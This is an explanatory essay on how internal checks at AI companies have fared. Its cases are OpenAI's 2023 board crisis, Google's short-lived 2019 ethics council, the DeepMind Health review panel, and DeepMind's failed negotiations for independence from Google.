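# How internal oversight has fared at AI companies other than OpenAI

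## The claim at issue and how a company's conduct can test it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have set up many internal checks, which are bodies, teams, rules or legal structures meant to restrain a company's own decisions about AI. Examples include ethics councils, safety teams, charters, trusts and published policies. Companies practise self-regulation when they write and enforce such rules for themselves, individually or as an industry, without being legally required to. Governments have to decide how far to rely on self-regulation and how much to impose from outside, and people who argue that it fails often cite a single episode.

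OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital, the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors wrote in a statement published that day that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit arm, had only moments' notice. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes what followed. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft then announced that he would join it to lead a new research team. On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman came back and the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the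 chief scientist, signed it even though he had taken part in the dismissal as a director. Two days later the board gave in. Altman returned, every director but one left, and Microsoft gained what OpenAI called a "non-voting observer" on the new board.

### Three versions of the conclusion

Commentators soon drew a lesson about the whole industry. Chowdhury, in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a month later that the affair proved that companies cannot police themselves. A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cited it as a sign of self-regulation's shortcomings. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* argued similarly that holding powerful corporations to account is too important to leave to directors the corporations themselves appoint, though its authors had little more faith in state regulators. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors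 who had lost their seats, wanted governments to step in. They wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024) that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

The general conclusion behind these statements is that AI companies' internal checks give way in costly tests and so cannot replace outside regulation. A costly test is an occasion on which obeying a check would cost the company money, speed, staff or control. People who assert the general conclusion may mean any of three things:

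- OpenAI's structure, a nonprofit board on top of a business full of investors, was fragile.
- Internal checks of whatever kind usually give way under commercial pressure.
- The AI industry as a whole cannot regulate itself.

The events of November 2023 are strong evidence that OpenAI's structure was fragile, for reasons fairly specific to OpenAI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, traces the collapse to a gap in the design. The founders had insulated the board from shareholders but then given large financial stakes to employees and Microsoft, whose labour and computing power the company could not do without. In February 2024 employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so the staff who threatened to leave also had a large financial interest in the outcome. McCauley described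 another weakness when she testified in a lawsuit over OpenAI in May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them.

A company with a different ownership structure, or without a single dominant supplier, might not share these weaknesses. Toner and McCauley try to extend the point to other companies by arguing that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. The argument has some force, because a board with the legal right to dismiss the chief executive could not make the dismissal last, and an advisory panel without that right looks weaker still. But it assumes that the check with the most formal power is also the most likely to succeed, which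 is doubtful. Dismissing a popular chief executive without warning is about the most provocative thing a board can do. A review team that delays a product by a month asks much less of the company and may meet much less resistance. Finding out whether internal checks usually fail requires looking at other kinds of check in other companies, including any that worked.

The claim about the whole industry needs a different kind of evidence, because it concerns how companies affect one another. One company's boardroom crisis is hardly evidence about that. Fried and Reiter argue that safety-minded directors at one or two firms would do society little good even if they did their job, because rivals without such directors would rush to take the profitable opportunities those firms gave up. If they are right, the industry could fail to regulate itself even if some companies' checks worked.

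### Five kinds of internal check

An outside advisory body is a panel of people, usually academics or other specialists, whom a company invites from outside to review its plans or products. The panel can ask questions and give advice, but it normally cannot compel the company to answer or to follow the advice, and it sees only what the company chooses to show it. Its members can use their reputations to put pressure on the company by criticising it in public or resigning, which embarrasses the company but does not by itself stop a product.

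In-house teams see far more, and see it earlier. A responsible-AI team's job is to find and reduce harms from its company's products, and it can test a system, repair it or warn against its release. It can block a release only if managers have given it that authority, and they can take the authority back or close the team. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team at OpenAI that studied the risks of highly capable AI, testified in 2026 that the company told her in 2024 it was dissolving the team. OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping such systems under human control. The Mendocino Voice reported that OpenAI gave the members a chance to find other jobs in the company. Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work, and left.

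A written policy may be a short list of principles or a detailed document setting out which tests a system must pass before release. It lets employees and outsiders compare the company's conduct with the text. But someone must have the authority to decide that a product breaches the policy, and the company can usually rewrite it.

Pressure from staff has no formal standing, but it can be very powerful where skilled people are scarce. Employees cannot compel a decision as a court or a board can, but by signing petitions, refusing work or resigning they can do serious damage to a company that ignores them. Their pressure does not always favour caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated its board, and Fan and Nguyen (2025) note in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the signatories of the staff letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. Microsoft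 had promised all of them jobs, so they also had somewhere to go.

The last of the five kinds of check is the company's legal structure, which determines who appoints and removes the directors and what duties those directors owe. It is the most binding of the five, because courts can enforce it and managers cannot undo it on their own. But it works slowly and indirectly, because directors meet only occasionally, rely mostly on executives for information, and rarely decide on individual products.

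### Public benefit corporations and shares with extra votes

Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital investors in an ordinary start-up ask for board seats in return for their money and often hold most of the votes. Through the board, they can hire and fire senior managers. A founder who wants the company to put another purpose ahead of returns has to change this arrangement, and AI companies have used two legal devices to do so.

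A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than shareholders' returns. Delaware, where OpenAI's for-profit arm is incorporated, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its founding certificate. Neither the statute nor the courts have settled how to balance these when they conflict. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why the duty is hard to enforce. Members of the public have no right to sue over the balance. Shareholders can sue, but under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. Shareholders also have little reason to object when directors favor profit.

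The form therefore protects directors who want to give up profit for the public purpose, but does little to compel reluctant ones. In lecture slides on corporate law and AI, Gadinis (2026) writes of such structures: "Form widens the freedom to choose. It never guarantees the choice". Andrew Muchin Goldblatt is more critical in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a paper whose abstract appeared on LexBlog. He argues that legislators designed the form for businesses that wanted to add a mission, whereas OpenAI, which adopted it in October 2025, was a mission-driven organisation that wanted to legitimise profit. The legal protection for directors who depart from profit to pursue a mission now also covers directors who depart from a mission to pursue profit.

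A company can write stricter duties into its own charter. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's 2025 charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the controlling nonprofit can halt a model's release. According to Fried and Reiter, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, apparently insisted on the rule that puts safety first, and can in principle intervene if the committee neglects its duties. Because of these officials' role, OpenAI's present structure is a poor example of pure self-regulation.

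The other device is to separate votes from ownership. Suppose a company issues 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each and gives its founder 10 million special shares with ten votes each. The founder owns 10% of the company but casts 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53%, which is enough to outvote everyone else combined. Lawyers call this a dual-class structure. Special shares can also carry a right to choose directors. OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the for-profit company, but it alone appoints all the directors. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree, but they cannot choose the replacements.

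*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on the theory of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who list unequal voting rights among the ways a founder could keep a company to its social commitments. Those commitments then depend on the founder's continued interest in them, because extra votes shield whoever holds them from investors who want more caution as well as from those who want more profit.

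### Five questions for every case

Checks as different as an ethics panel and a controlling foundation are hard to compare directly. The same five questions apply to all of them:

1. What could the check compel? A right to be consulted is a different thing from a power to stop a release.
2. Who could override it? An override is the power of managers, founders or investors to set a check aside, and the steps this takes matter as much as the power. Closing a team may need one executive's decision; changing a charter may need a shareholder vote or a regulator's consent.
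3. Did it meet a costly test? If managers already wanted to do what the check required, their obedience is weak evidence that it restrained them.
4. What happened? The check may have held, given way or disappeared, and the people who used it may or may not have achieved what they wanted.
5. How good is the evidence? Documents from the time and sworn testimony count for more than anonymous recollections or a company's description of itself.

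The events at OpenAI in November 2023 were less tidy than the usual account suggests. On paper, the board could compel almost anything, and no investor had a legal right to overrule it. In practice, the staff and Microsoft overrode it by threatening to move the people who made the company valuable. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever later testified he signed the staff letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

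What the crisis tested is less clear. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for a committee of the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Fried and Reiter, relying largely on press reports, think that worry about haste and safety played a part. Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, which Altman disputed in court. These accounts are closer than they look, because a board that cannot rely on its chief executive's reports cannot judge whether the products are safe. Still, the directors were trying to remove a chief executive, so November 2023 offers at most indirect evidence about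 whether a board can hold back a profitable product that it believes to be dangerous.

The record is unusually good for a boardroom dispute, but it has limits. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of 700 employees signed, while Fried and Reiter report 700 of 770. Much of the sworn testimony comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit, in which Musk, an early funder, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its founding purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and according to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The directors testified from memory, and they have a stake in how others see the affair.

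For many checks the answer to the third question is no, or nobody outside the company can tell. A check that has never faced a costly test gives no evidence about whether it would hold. Fried and Reiter's other main example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, shows that a lack of public conflict can be mistaken for success. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors with the power to overrule it on the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their differences in private, and an outsider could have thought the arrangement was working. Then in 2021 the directors announced that they would end sales through their Israeli licensee. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, and Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to go on selling. Pessimists should be equally cautious, because a safety board that has never had to refuse its company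 anything may be powerless or may just not have faced the occasion, so its record doesn't support the general conclusion.

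## Google's outside advisers: the 2019 ethics council and the DeepMind Health panel

Google and DeepMind, the London AI company it bought in 2014, each set up a panel of outsiders to examine its work, and neither lasted long. Google cancelled its council in 2019 before it had met. The panel at DeepMind Health, the division that worked with hospitals, ran for about two and a half years and published two detailed reports. Neither panel could force the company to do anything, but the DeepMind reviewers could see far more of the company's work than Google's council could, and were free to say what they liked about it.

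### A council that lasted nine days

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019 to help it apply its AI Principles, the ethical rules it had adopted the previous June. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) gives facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples of what the eight members would consider. They were to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The Vox article *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) also lists military uses of AI and its usefulness to authoritarian states as topics.

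The council had no authority over Google. In a document with the members' biographies, Google (2019) described the council's purpose as providing "a diverse set of perspectives to inform our work". The company did not promise, there or in the announcement, to follow the advice or even to answer it. Joanna Bryson, a member who worked on AI ethics at the University of Bath, later confirmed that nobody had ever meant the council to have executive control. Bryson also wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that it was not an ethics board, although the press usually called it one.

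Besides Bryson, Google had invited Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician; De Kai, a specialist in machine translation; Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford; and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. Most of the controversy was over the two remaining members: Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company that worked for the defence industry.

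Acquisti withdrew within days, writing on Twitter that the council was not "the right forum for me to engage in this important work" (O'Brien and Lerman, *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*). On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for James's removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). They wrote that by choosing her Google had put "proximity to power" ahead of the wellbeing of the people those views would hurt. *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (Bergen, 2019) reports hundreds of signatures, while *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2019) attributes the letter to 2,476 employees, probably because the count was still rising. The objection to Gibbens was quieter. MIT Technology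 Review called her a contentious choice because thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, under which Google supplied the US military with AI for analysing drone footage.

On 4 April Google ended the council. It said publicly only that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and that it would find other ways of getting outside opinions. In July, Senator Ted Cruz questioned Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, about the decision at a hearing. Del Guidice (2019) covered the exchange in *Ted Cruz Presses Executive on Why Google Disbanded Panel* for The Daily Signal, an outlet then tied to the Heritage Foundation. Bhatia denied that Google had acted in response to the petition, which he said about 2% of staff had signed. He said the council was no longer viable because "a number of members" other than James had withdrawn.

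His account is hard to reconcile with what the members did in public. The BBC's *Google's ethics board shut down* mentions one resignation, and both Bryson and Floridi had said they would stay. Others may have told Google privately that they wanted to leave. Still, the petition had been running for three days when the council ended, and it very likely played some part.

### Why the council collapsed

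Many critics thought the staff were right to reject a badly chosen council. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* quoted a dozen or so specialists, several of whom blamed the selection. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, said the council had only one philosopher, and compared this to a legal council with a single lawyer. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained that Google had never explained its criteria. Bryson was willing to serve, but told the Telegraph that she didn't think Google had "done a very good job" (quoted in DIGIT). Floridi, who had joined an earlier Google council on the right to be forgotten in 2014, also decided to stay and wrote a blog post about his decision, as The Register (2019) reported.

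James wrote in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019) that she had joined to test her thinking against people who might disagree with her, and that Google had "given in to the mentality of a rage mob". She also thought the employees' description of her was absurd, since as a black child in Virginia she had been among the first to integrate a white school. Bryson, who calls herself a liberal, partly agreed with her. Google staff had told Bryson that they wanted forceful, critical people who could sit down together and change their minds, and who differed from one another and from Google's employees. Bryson thought Google had assembled exactly that kind of council. She told The Register that she would have tried to win James over in the meetings.

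Both sides wanted diversity but meant different things by it. James meant the range of political opinion in the country. The employees cared more about the people whom AI systems might harm, and did not want someone they considered hostile to those people judging the risks. Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher at the institute Data & Society, made this argument, saying that politically marginal groups were likely to suffer the worst effects of automated decisions. A company can reasonably build a panel on either idea, but Google had not said publicly which it was following, so its critics had to infer it from the members it chose.

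Activists were only partly responsible for the end of the council. Their petition asked Google to remove one member, James, but Google's managers dismissed everyone, giving up seven seats that the petition had not mentioned. Google could have replaced James, defended her, or delayed the first meeting while it explained itself.

A more cynical view is that the council was for show, and that little was lost when it ended. Ben Wagner, a researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, told O'Brien and Lerman that such initiatives were "ethics-washing", an imitation of ethics meant to keep regulators away. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another AI company over its work on Project Maven, said much the same of any oversight body that could not restrain the company it advised. The council's design gives this view some support. Its members could only advise, and four meetings a year is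 very little for a company that changes its products constantly.

Bryson's account of the planned first meeting is the best evidence against the cynics' view that the council was purely decorative. Google had drafted an internal policy on face recognition and wanted the members to "stress test" it for a full day, at least a quarter of all the time it expected from them. But Bryson was relying on what Google's staff had told her, and a company can hold a sincere discussion and then ignore it. Her own opinion varied. On 5 April she wrote on Twitter that "the people who called me naive were right", yet in her blog post that month she argued that everyone would be less safe because the council had not met.

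Nobody can settle this from what happened, because the council never gave any advice and so never faced a hard test. Its collapse suggests that a company setting up such a body should explain how it picks advisers and what it wants from them, and should introduce them to one another before it announces them. (Bryson recalled that an email "finally" revealed her colleagues' names.) The collapse also shows how easily Google could override such a council, since the company dissolved it with a three-sentence note above the original announcement.

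### The reviewers at DeepMind Health

DeepMind founded its health division in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that often has no early symptoms. Streams did not yet use AI, but it used patient records from the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS). A company owned by Google was bound to attract suspicion for handling such records, and DeepMind announced an Independent Review Panel at the same time as the division.

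DeepMind chose the nine reviewers. *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017) quotes a foreword in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, explained that the company wanted people of integrity "who could be angry and critical". None of the nine was an expert on data protection, Quartz reported, although data protection was people's main worry.

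DeepMind gave the panel's reviewers remarkable access for a private company. Huppert, who chaired the panel, writes in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that the reviewers signed no confidentiality agreements and could ask for anything except confidential patient data. They also had a budget to commission their own investigations. Their only real obligation was to publish a report each year, and DeepMind had no say in what they wrote.

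The DeepMind Health panel hired a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the locks on the data centre, and published the findings in full, including a handful of minor faults. Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar audit, but it told him there was no need because it already knew its software was secure.

The reviewers also commissioned a legal opinion on the Royal Free agreement. UK law distinguishes between a data controller, which decides how personal data may be used, and a data processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Critics said that DeepMind had more control than a processor is allowed. The panel's lawyer disagreed and concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, likewise treated DeepMind as a processor, but ruled that the Royal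 Free had breached the Data Protection Act when it supplied patients' details for testing the app. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and "got that wrong". The panel could not have prevented the breach, because the work began in 2015, before the panel existed.

### What the 2018 report asked for

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) often praised the company in its second report, in June 2018. A year earlier, the panel had criticised DeepMind for doing little to involve the public. DeepMind had since set up a group of patients and carers, and the panel considered public engagement the area of the company's work that had changed most. DeepMind had also dealt with the security faults, hired a new head of information governance and put more hospital contracts on its website.

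The panel was less satisfied about money. It found no sign that DeepMind Health planned to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and the contracts it had read clearly limited what the company could do. But the company hadn't decided how it would make a profit, or whether it needed to. The reviewers warned that people would assume the worst if the company stayed silent. As an example, they cited the promise on DeepMind's website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", when a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud computing service. The reviewers thought the service was secure, but they could see why someone might think DeepMind had broken its promise.

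DeepMind Health had promised to do more than the law required, and the reviewers asked what would happen if Alphabet, Google's parent company, ordered it to stop, or if a new chief executive took over. "Could this all be ended?" they wrote. They recommended that DeepMind Health separate itself more firmly from both Alphabet and the rest of DeepMind, and look for ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. King (2018) welcomed the panel's "robust challenges" in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*.

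Within months, an internal reorganisation dissolved the division. Its research returned to the main part of DeepMind, whose leaders were seeking more independence from Google, and its hospital products moved to Google Health. The panel closed because it had nothing left to review. Huppert notes that neither successor adopted an equivalent arrangement, although either could have kept the panel on. He does not suggest that anyone at Alphabet wanted to punish the reviewers, and a large company may have ordinary reasons for combining its health projects.

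The panel did better than the council on most counts, but it was also shut down. Its members changed how DeepMind Health worked, and the evidence for this is fairly good, since the reports set out the recommendations and the company's replies side by side. But most of those changes, such as fixing a security fault or consulting patients, cost a company of Google's size almost nothing and helped to sell the product. The recommendation to make commitments binding on the owner would really have limited Alphabet, but the reorganisation overtook it before anyone had to overrule the panel or even make a decision.

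### Do outsiders have the wrong incentives?

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist who wrote a history of DeepMind, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin complained about the incentives of outside reviewers. The general worry is that such reviewers might exaggerate small faults and harm the company. They have no stake in whether a product succeeds or is late, while criticism gets into the newspapers and makes them look independent.

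The DeepMind panel's record does not fit this description very well. Reviewers seeking attention would hardly have published a legal opinion that cleared the company, or praised its work with patients. Huppert places more of the blame on journalists, who were used to reports that companies had cleaned up before release and so treated any criticism as a hint of something worse. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) led with one of the report's complaints. This was fair as news, but it made the headline harsher than the report. Brin could reply that it makes little difference to Google whether the reviewers or the reporters cause the bad publicity. A company that allows honest criticism may look worse than a rival that allows none, and this discourages others from copying it.

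The reviewers also faced pressure to be lenient. They had at first worked unpaid to show their independence, but found that this could not last as the workload grew, and proposed a fee of £6,157 a year. Under their 2018 agreement with DeepMind, a DeepMind executive had the final say on new appointments, and the reviewers would give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. These terms were modest, and the fee was too small to buy many people's silence, but a reviewer who hoped for another term had some reason not to annoy the company.

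Employees' salaries and promotions, and often their savings, depend on the company, so they may be too slow to find fault with it. If outsiders tend to be too quick, that is a reason to include some, provided they know enough to be accurate. Meg Leta Jones, who teaches at Georgetown University, went further after Google's council collapsed, telling MIT Technology Review that technology companies needed antagonists more than friendly partnerships.

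The panel needed access to report accurately, and Huppert describes a problem with access that it never solved. DeepMind did not require the reviewers to sign confidentiality agreements, so they could publish whatever they learned about DeepMind Health. But without those agreements, nobody could tell them what was happening at Alphabet, where the decisions that most affected their work were made.

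## DeepMind's attempts to gain independence from Google

Google absorbed DeepMind's health division in November 2018 and gave the partner hospitals only three days' notice, Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843. By then DeepMind's founders had spent more than two years trying to prevent Google from making such decisions about the rest of the company. They wanted a board on which Google's parent, Alphabet, would hold only a third of the seats, and a legal form without shareholders. At one point they were confident enough to announce the change to their staff. Their talks with Google ended in 2021, and Google remained the sole owner.

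Most of what outsiders know about the negotiation comes from two journalists. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that it had ended. Sebastian Mallaby gives a much longer account in his book *The Infinity Machine*, which the magazine Colossus excerpted in March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations says in *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* that Mallaby spoke for more than thirty hours with Hassabis, the co-founder who ran DeepMind. Those conversations help explain the book's precise dates and sums, but they also call for some care, because Hassabis was recalling a dispute with a company that still employed him.

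### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014. Hodson puts the price at $600 million, while Smith, who writes for Sifted, a publication about European start-ups, puts it at $400 million. Hodson says that Hassabis did not have to sell, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. This put him in a good position to set terms, which he spent much of 2013 negotiating.

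Google promised to set up an ethics board. Hassabis also sold the company on the understanding that Google would keep DeepMind's technology out of weapons. The LessWrong post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (2026) mentions this condition when discussing Google's later work for the Pentagon.

Hodson also uncovered the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers had drafted. It gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might be developed. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that the agreement was a real legal protection for DeepMind, not just a gesture by Google. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement but said that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

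If Hodson's sources were right, the Ethics Board had far more formal power than Google's 2019 advisory council, which could only offer opinions. But that power concerned AGI, which nobody had yet built, and Google, as DeepMind's owner, still controlled budgets, senior appointments and products. The board's authority would also have depended on someone deciding that a particular system counted as AGI. Researchers disagree about what counts, and Google and DeepMind would have had opposite interests in the decision.

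The safety board that was supposed to follow the sale met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Four months later Musk helped to found OpenAI, which he and its other founders intended as a counterweight to Google. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, summarized the board's history as "one informal meeting; then effectively abandoned" in a comment that the LessWrong post reproduces. Outsiders who know enough about AI to judge a laboratory's plans, and are rich or prominent enough to speak freely, may also want to start a rival laboratory, which can make it difficult to recruit suitable members for such a board.

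A board that stopped meeting in 2015 is hard to reconcile with the powerful Ethics Board that Hodson's sources described in 2019. They may have been separate bodies, one a group of outside advisers and the other a panel that existed mainly in a contract. Or they may have been the same body, with legal rights that stayed in force although nobody used them. The Verge noted in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) that the board's membership and scope had always been unclear. There is no public record of an Ethics Board reviewing any of DeepMind's work, and a panel that does not meet would have difficulty noticing that the technology it is supposed to control has been developed.

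### A board of nine

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new holding company, Alphabet. Google co-founder Larry Page ran Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai ran Google, which remained by far Alphabet's largest business. Alphabet was meant to hold fairly separate companies, so DeepMind's founders could now propose that DeepMind become one of them without asking for anything unprecedented.

Mallaby describes a plan for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A majority would have taken five votes, so either company would have needed two of the independents to outvote the other. How the independents were chosen and what information they could get would therefore have mattered a great deal.

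The three independents would have had much less influence whenever Alphabet and DeepMind agreed, because the two companies together would have held six votes, enough to approve a risky product over the objections of all three. The negotiation was mostly about DeepMind's independence from its parent company rather than outside control of the laboratory, and the plan would have protected DeepMind better than it protected the public. This may not have troubled the founders, who thought of themselves as the cautious party.

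By the summer of 2016 there was a term sheet, a short document listing the main points of a deal before lawyers draft binding contracts. In November Pichai objected. He had a commercial reason, since Google's revenue paid for DeepMind's research and he had spent the year telling the public that Google was moving into an "AI first" era. Google would have lost one of the world's best AI laboratories just as he was rebuilding the company around AI.

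The founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby writes that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Hoffman, and that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to persuade Google to let DeepMind go.

Five billion dollars was a large sum at the time. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, as Hodson reported, and £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, according to The Verge. At the 2019 rate, Hoffman's pledge alone would have lasted about a year and a half, and the full $5 billion about seven and a half years, though costs were rising quickly. But the money would only have covered DeepMind's running costs and could not have forced Google to give up the company.

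In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told their staff that the company would become independent. The founders may have hoped the announcement would put pressure on Google, since withdrawing the promise would disappoint hundreds of people Google wanted to keep, but the arrangement fell apart within days.

Negotiations continued, and the terms under discussion in 2018 included $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year and more than twice what the company lost in 2019. This would have solved DeepMind's funding problem, but the company would have been independent only as long as Google kept paying. OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that a company's main supplier can have considerable influence without a vote on its board.

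### The legal form, and what Google already owned

The founders wanted DeepMind to become a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that charities, clubs and professional bodies often use. An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who can usually elect and dismiss the directors, receive dividends and sell their shares. A company limited by guarantee has no shares. Its members each promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company closes with debts. The members normally choose the directors, and the company's articles (its internal constitution) usually require it to spend any surplus on its stated purpose.

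This form would have protected DeepMind's mission because the company would have had no shares. Nobody could have bought control of it, and its directors would have had no shareholders demanding a return. The public benefit corporation, which several American AI companies have chosen, changes much less, because shareholders still own the business and usually elect the board.

The same features made the form unattractive to Google, which would have given up full ownership of DeepMind for only contractual rights, such as a licence to use its discoveries. Outside investors could not have bought a stake in a company without shares. DeepMind could have raised their money through a subsidiary with ordinary shares, much as OpenAI did in 2019, but those investors would have wanted influence over the subsidiary.

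According to Olson, the founders justified the change by arguing that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google replied that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much it had spent on DeepMind. Both positions are reasonable on their own terms. Google's shareholders had paid for years of research, and few boards would hand the results to an organisation they could not control. But the founders had said before the sale that AGI needed special treatment, so Google had reason to expect the subject to come up.

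Google owned DeepMind, its contracts and its intellectual property, so DeepMind could not change its legal form or transfer its technology without Google's consent. If the founders had used Hoffman's money to leave, they would have lost their code, models and access to Google's computers. They also had financial reasons to stay. Hodson wrote that the founders and early employees were approaching the date on which they could leave with all the money due to them from the sale, and that Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. A source told him that Alphabet had pushed the founders' date back by two years.

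DeepMind had some bargaining power. Hodson found that many of its researchers felt more attached to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and Google would rather employ them indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. The company also brought Google good publicity, especially after its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. It also had a sympathetic superior in Page, whose father had studied neural networks.

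These advantages resemble the ones that returned Sam Altman to OpenAI in 2023, but DeepMind had no equivalent of Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees. The nearest thing was Hoffman's pledge, which covered a fifth of the money the founders thought they needed. DeepMind also lost the benefit of Page's sympathy in December 2019, when he stepped down as head of Alphabet and Pichai, who had objected three years earlier, took over.

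### The end of the talks

DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the negotiations were over. According to Singh's (2021) *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, a summary of Olson's report written for the financial site Invezz, DeepMind's leaders had proposed a partial spin-out as well as the nonprofit form. Google accepted neither. The founders had also asked for a board on which Alphabet could not outvote everyone else. Olson reported that DeepMind's future work would instead be overseen by an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives, and identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly the company's highest review body.

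A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and was happy to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet’s full support". *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*, Patel's introduction to an interview with Hassabis for The Verge, partly supports this, saying that Google had run DeepMind as a separate company inside Alphabet. But Alphabet could still withdraw that autonomy, which the founders had been trying to make impossible.

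Olson's and Mallaby's accounts agree on the main facts: DeepMind asked for a structure like a nonprofit's, the talks lasted for years, and Google refused. Their agreement is more convincing because they reported the story in very different ways. Olson relied on people familiar with the plans and wrote within weeks of the talks ending, when DeepMind had good reason to play down the dispute. Mallaby wrote years later, with the cooperation of the main participant.

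The 2021 coverage can give the impression that Google listened politely to an unrealistic request and turned it down. The term sheet, staff announcement and $15 billion in Mallaby's account suggest that some of Alphabet's leaders took independence seriously for a couple of years. His account deserves more weight on these details because people who had been in the room could describe the successive offers. It deserves less weight on motives, because Hassabis had reasons to present the founders as concerned mainly with safety. They may also have wanted the freedom that most founders want from a corporate parent. The proposal would have served both aims, and no document from the time shows which mattered more to the founders.

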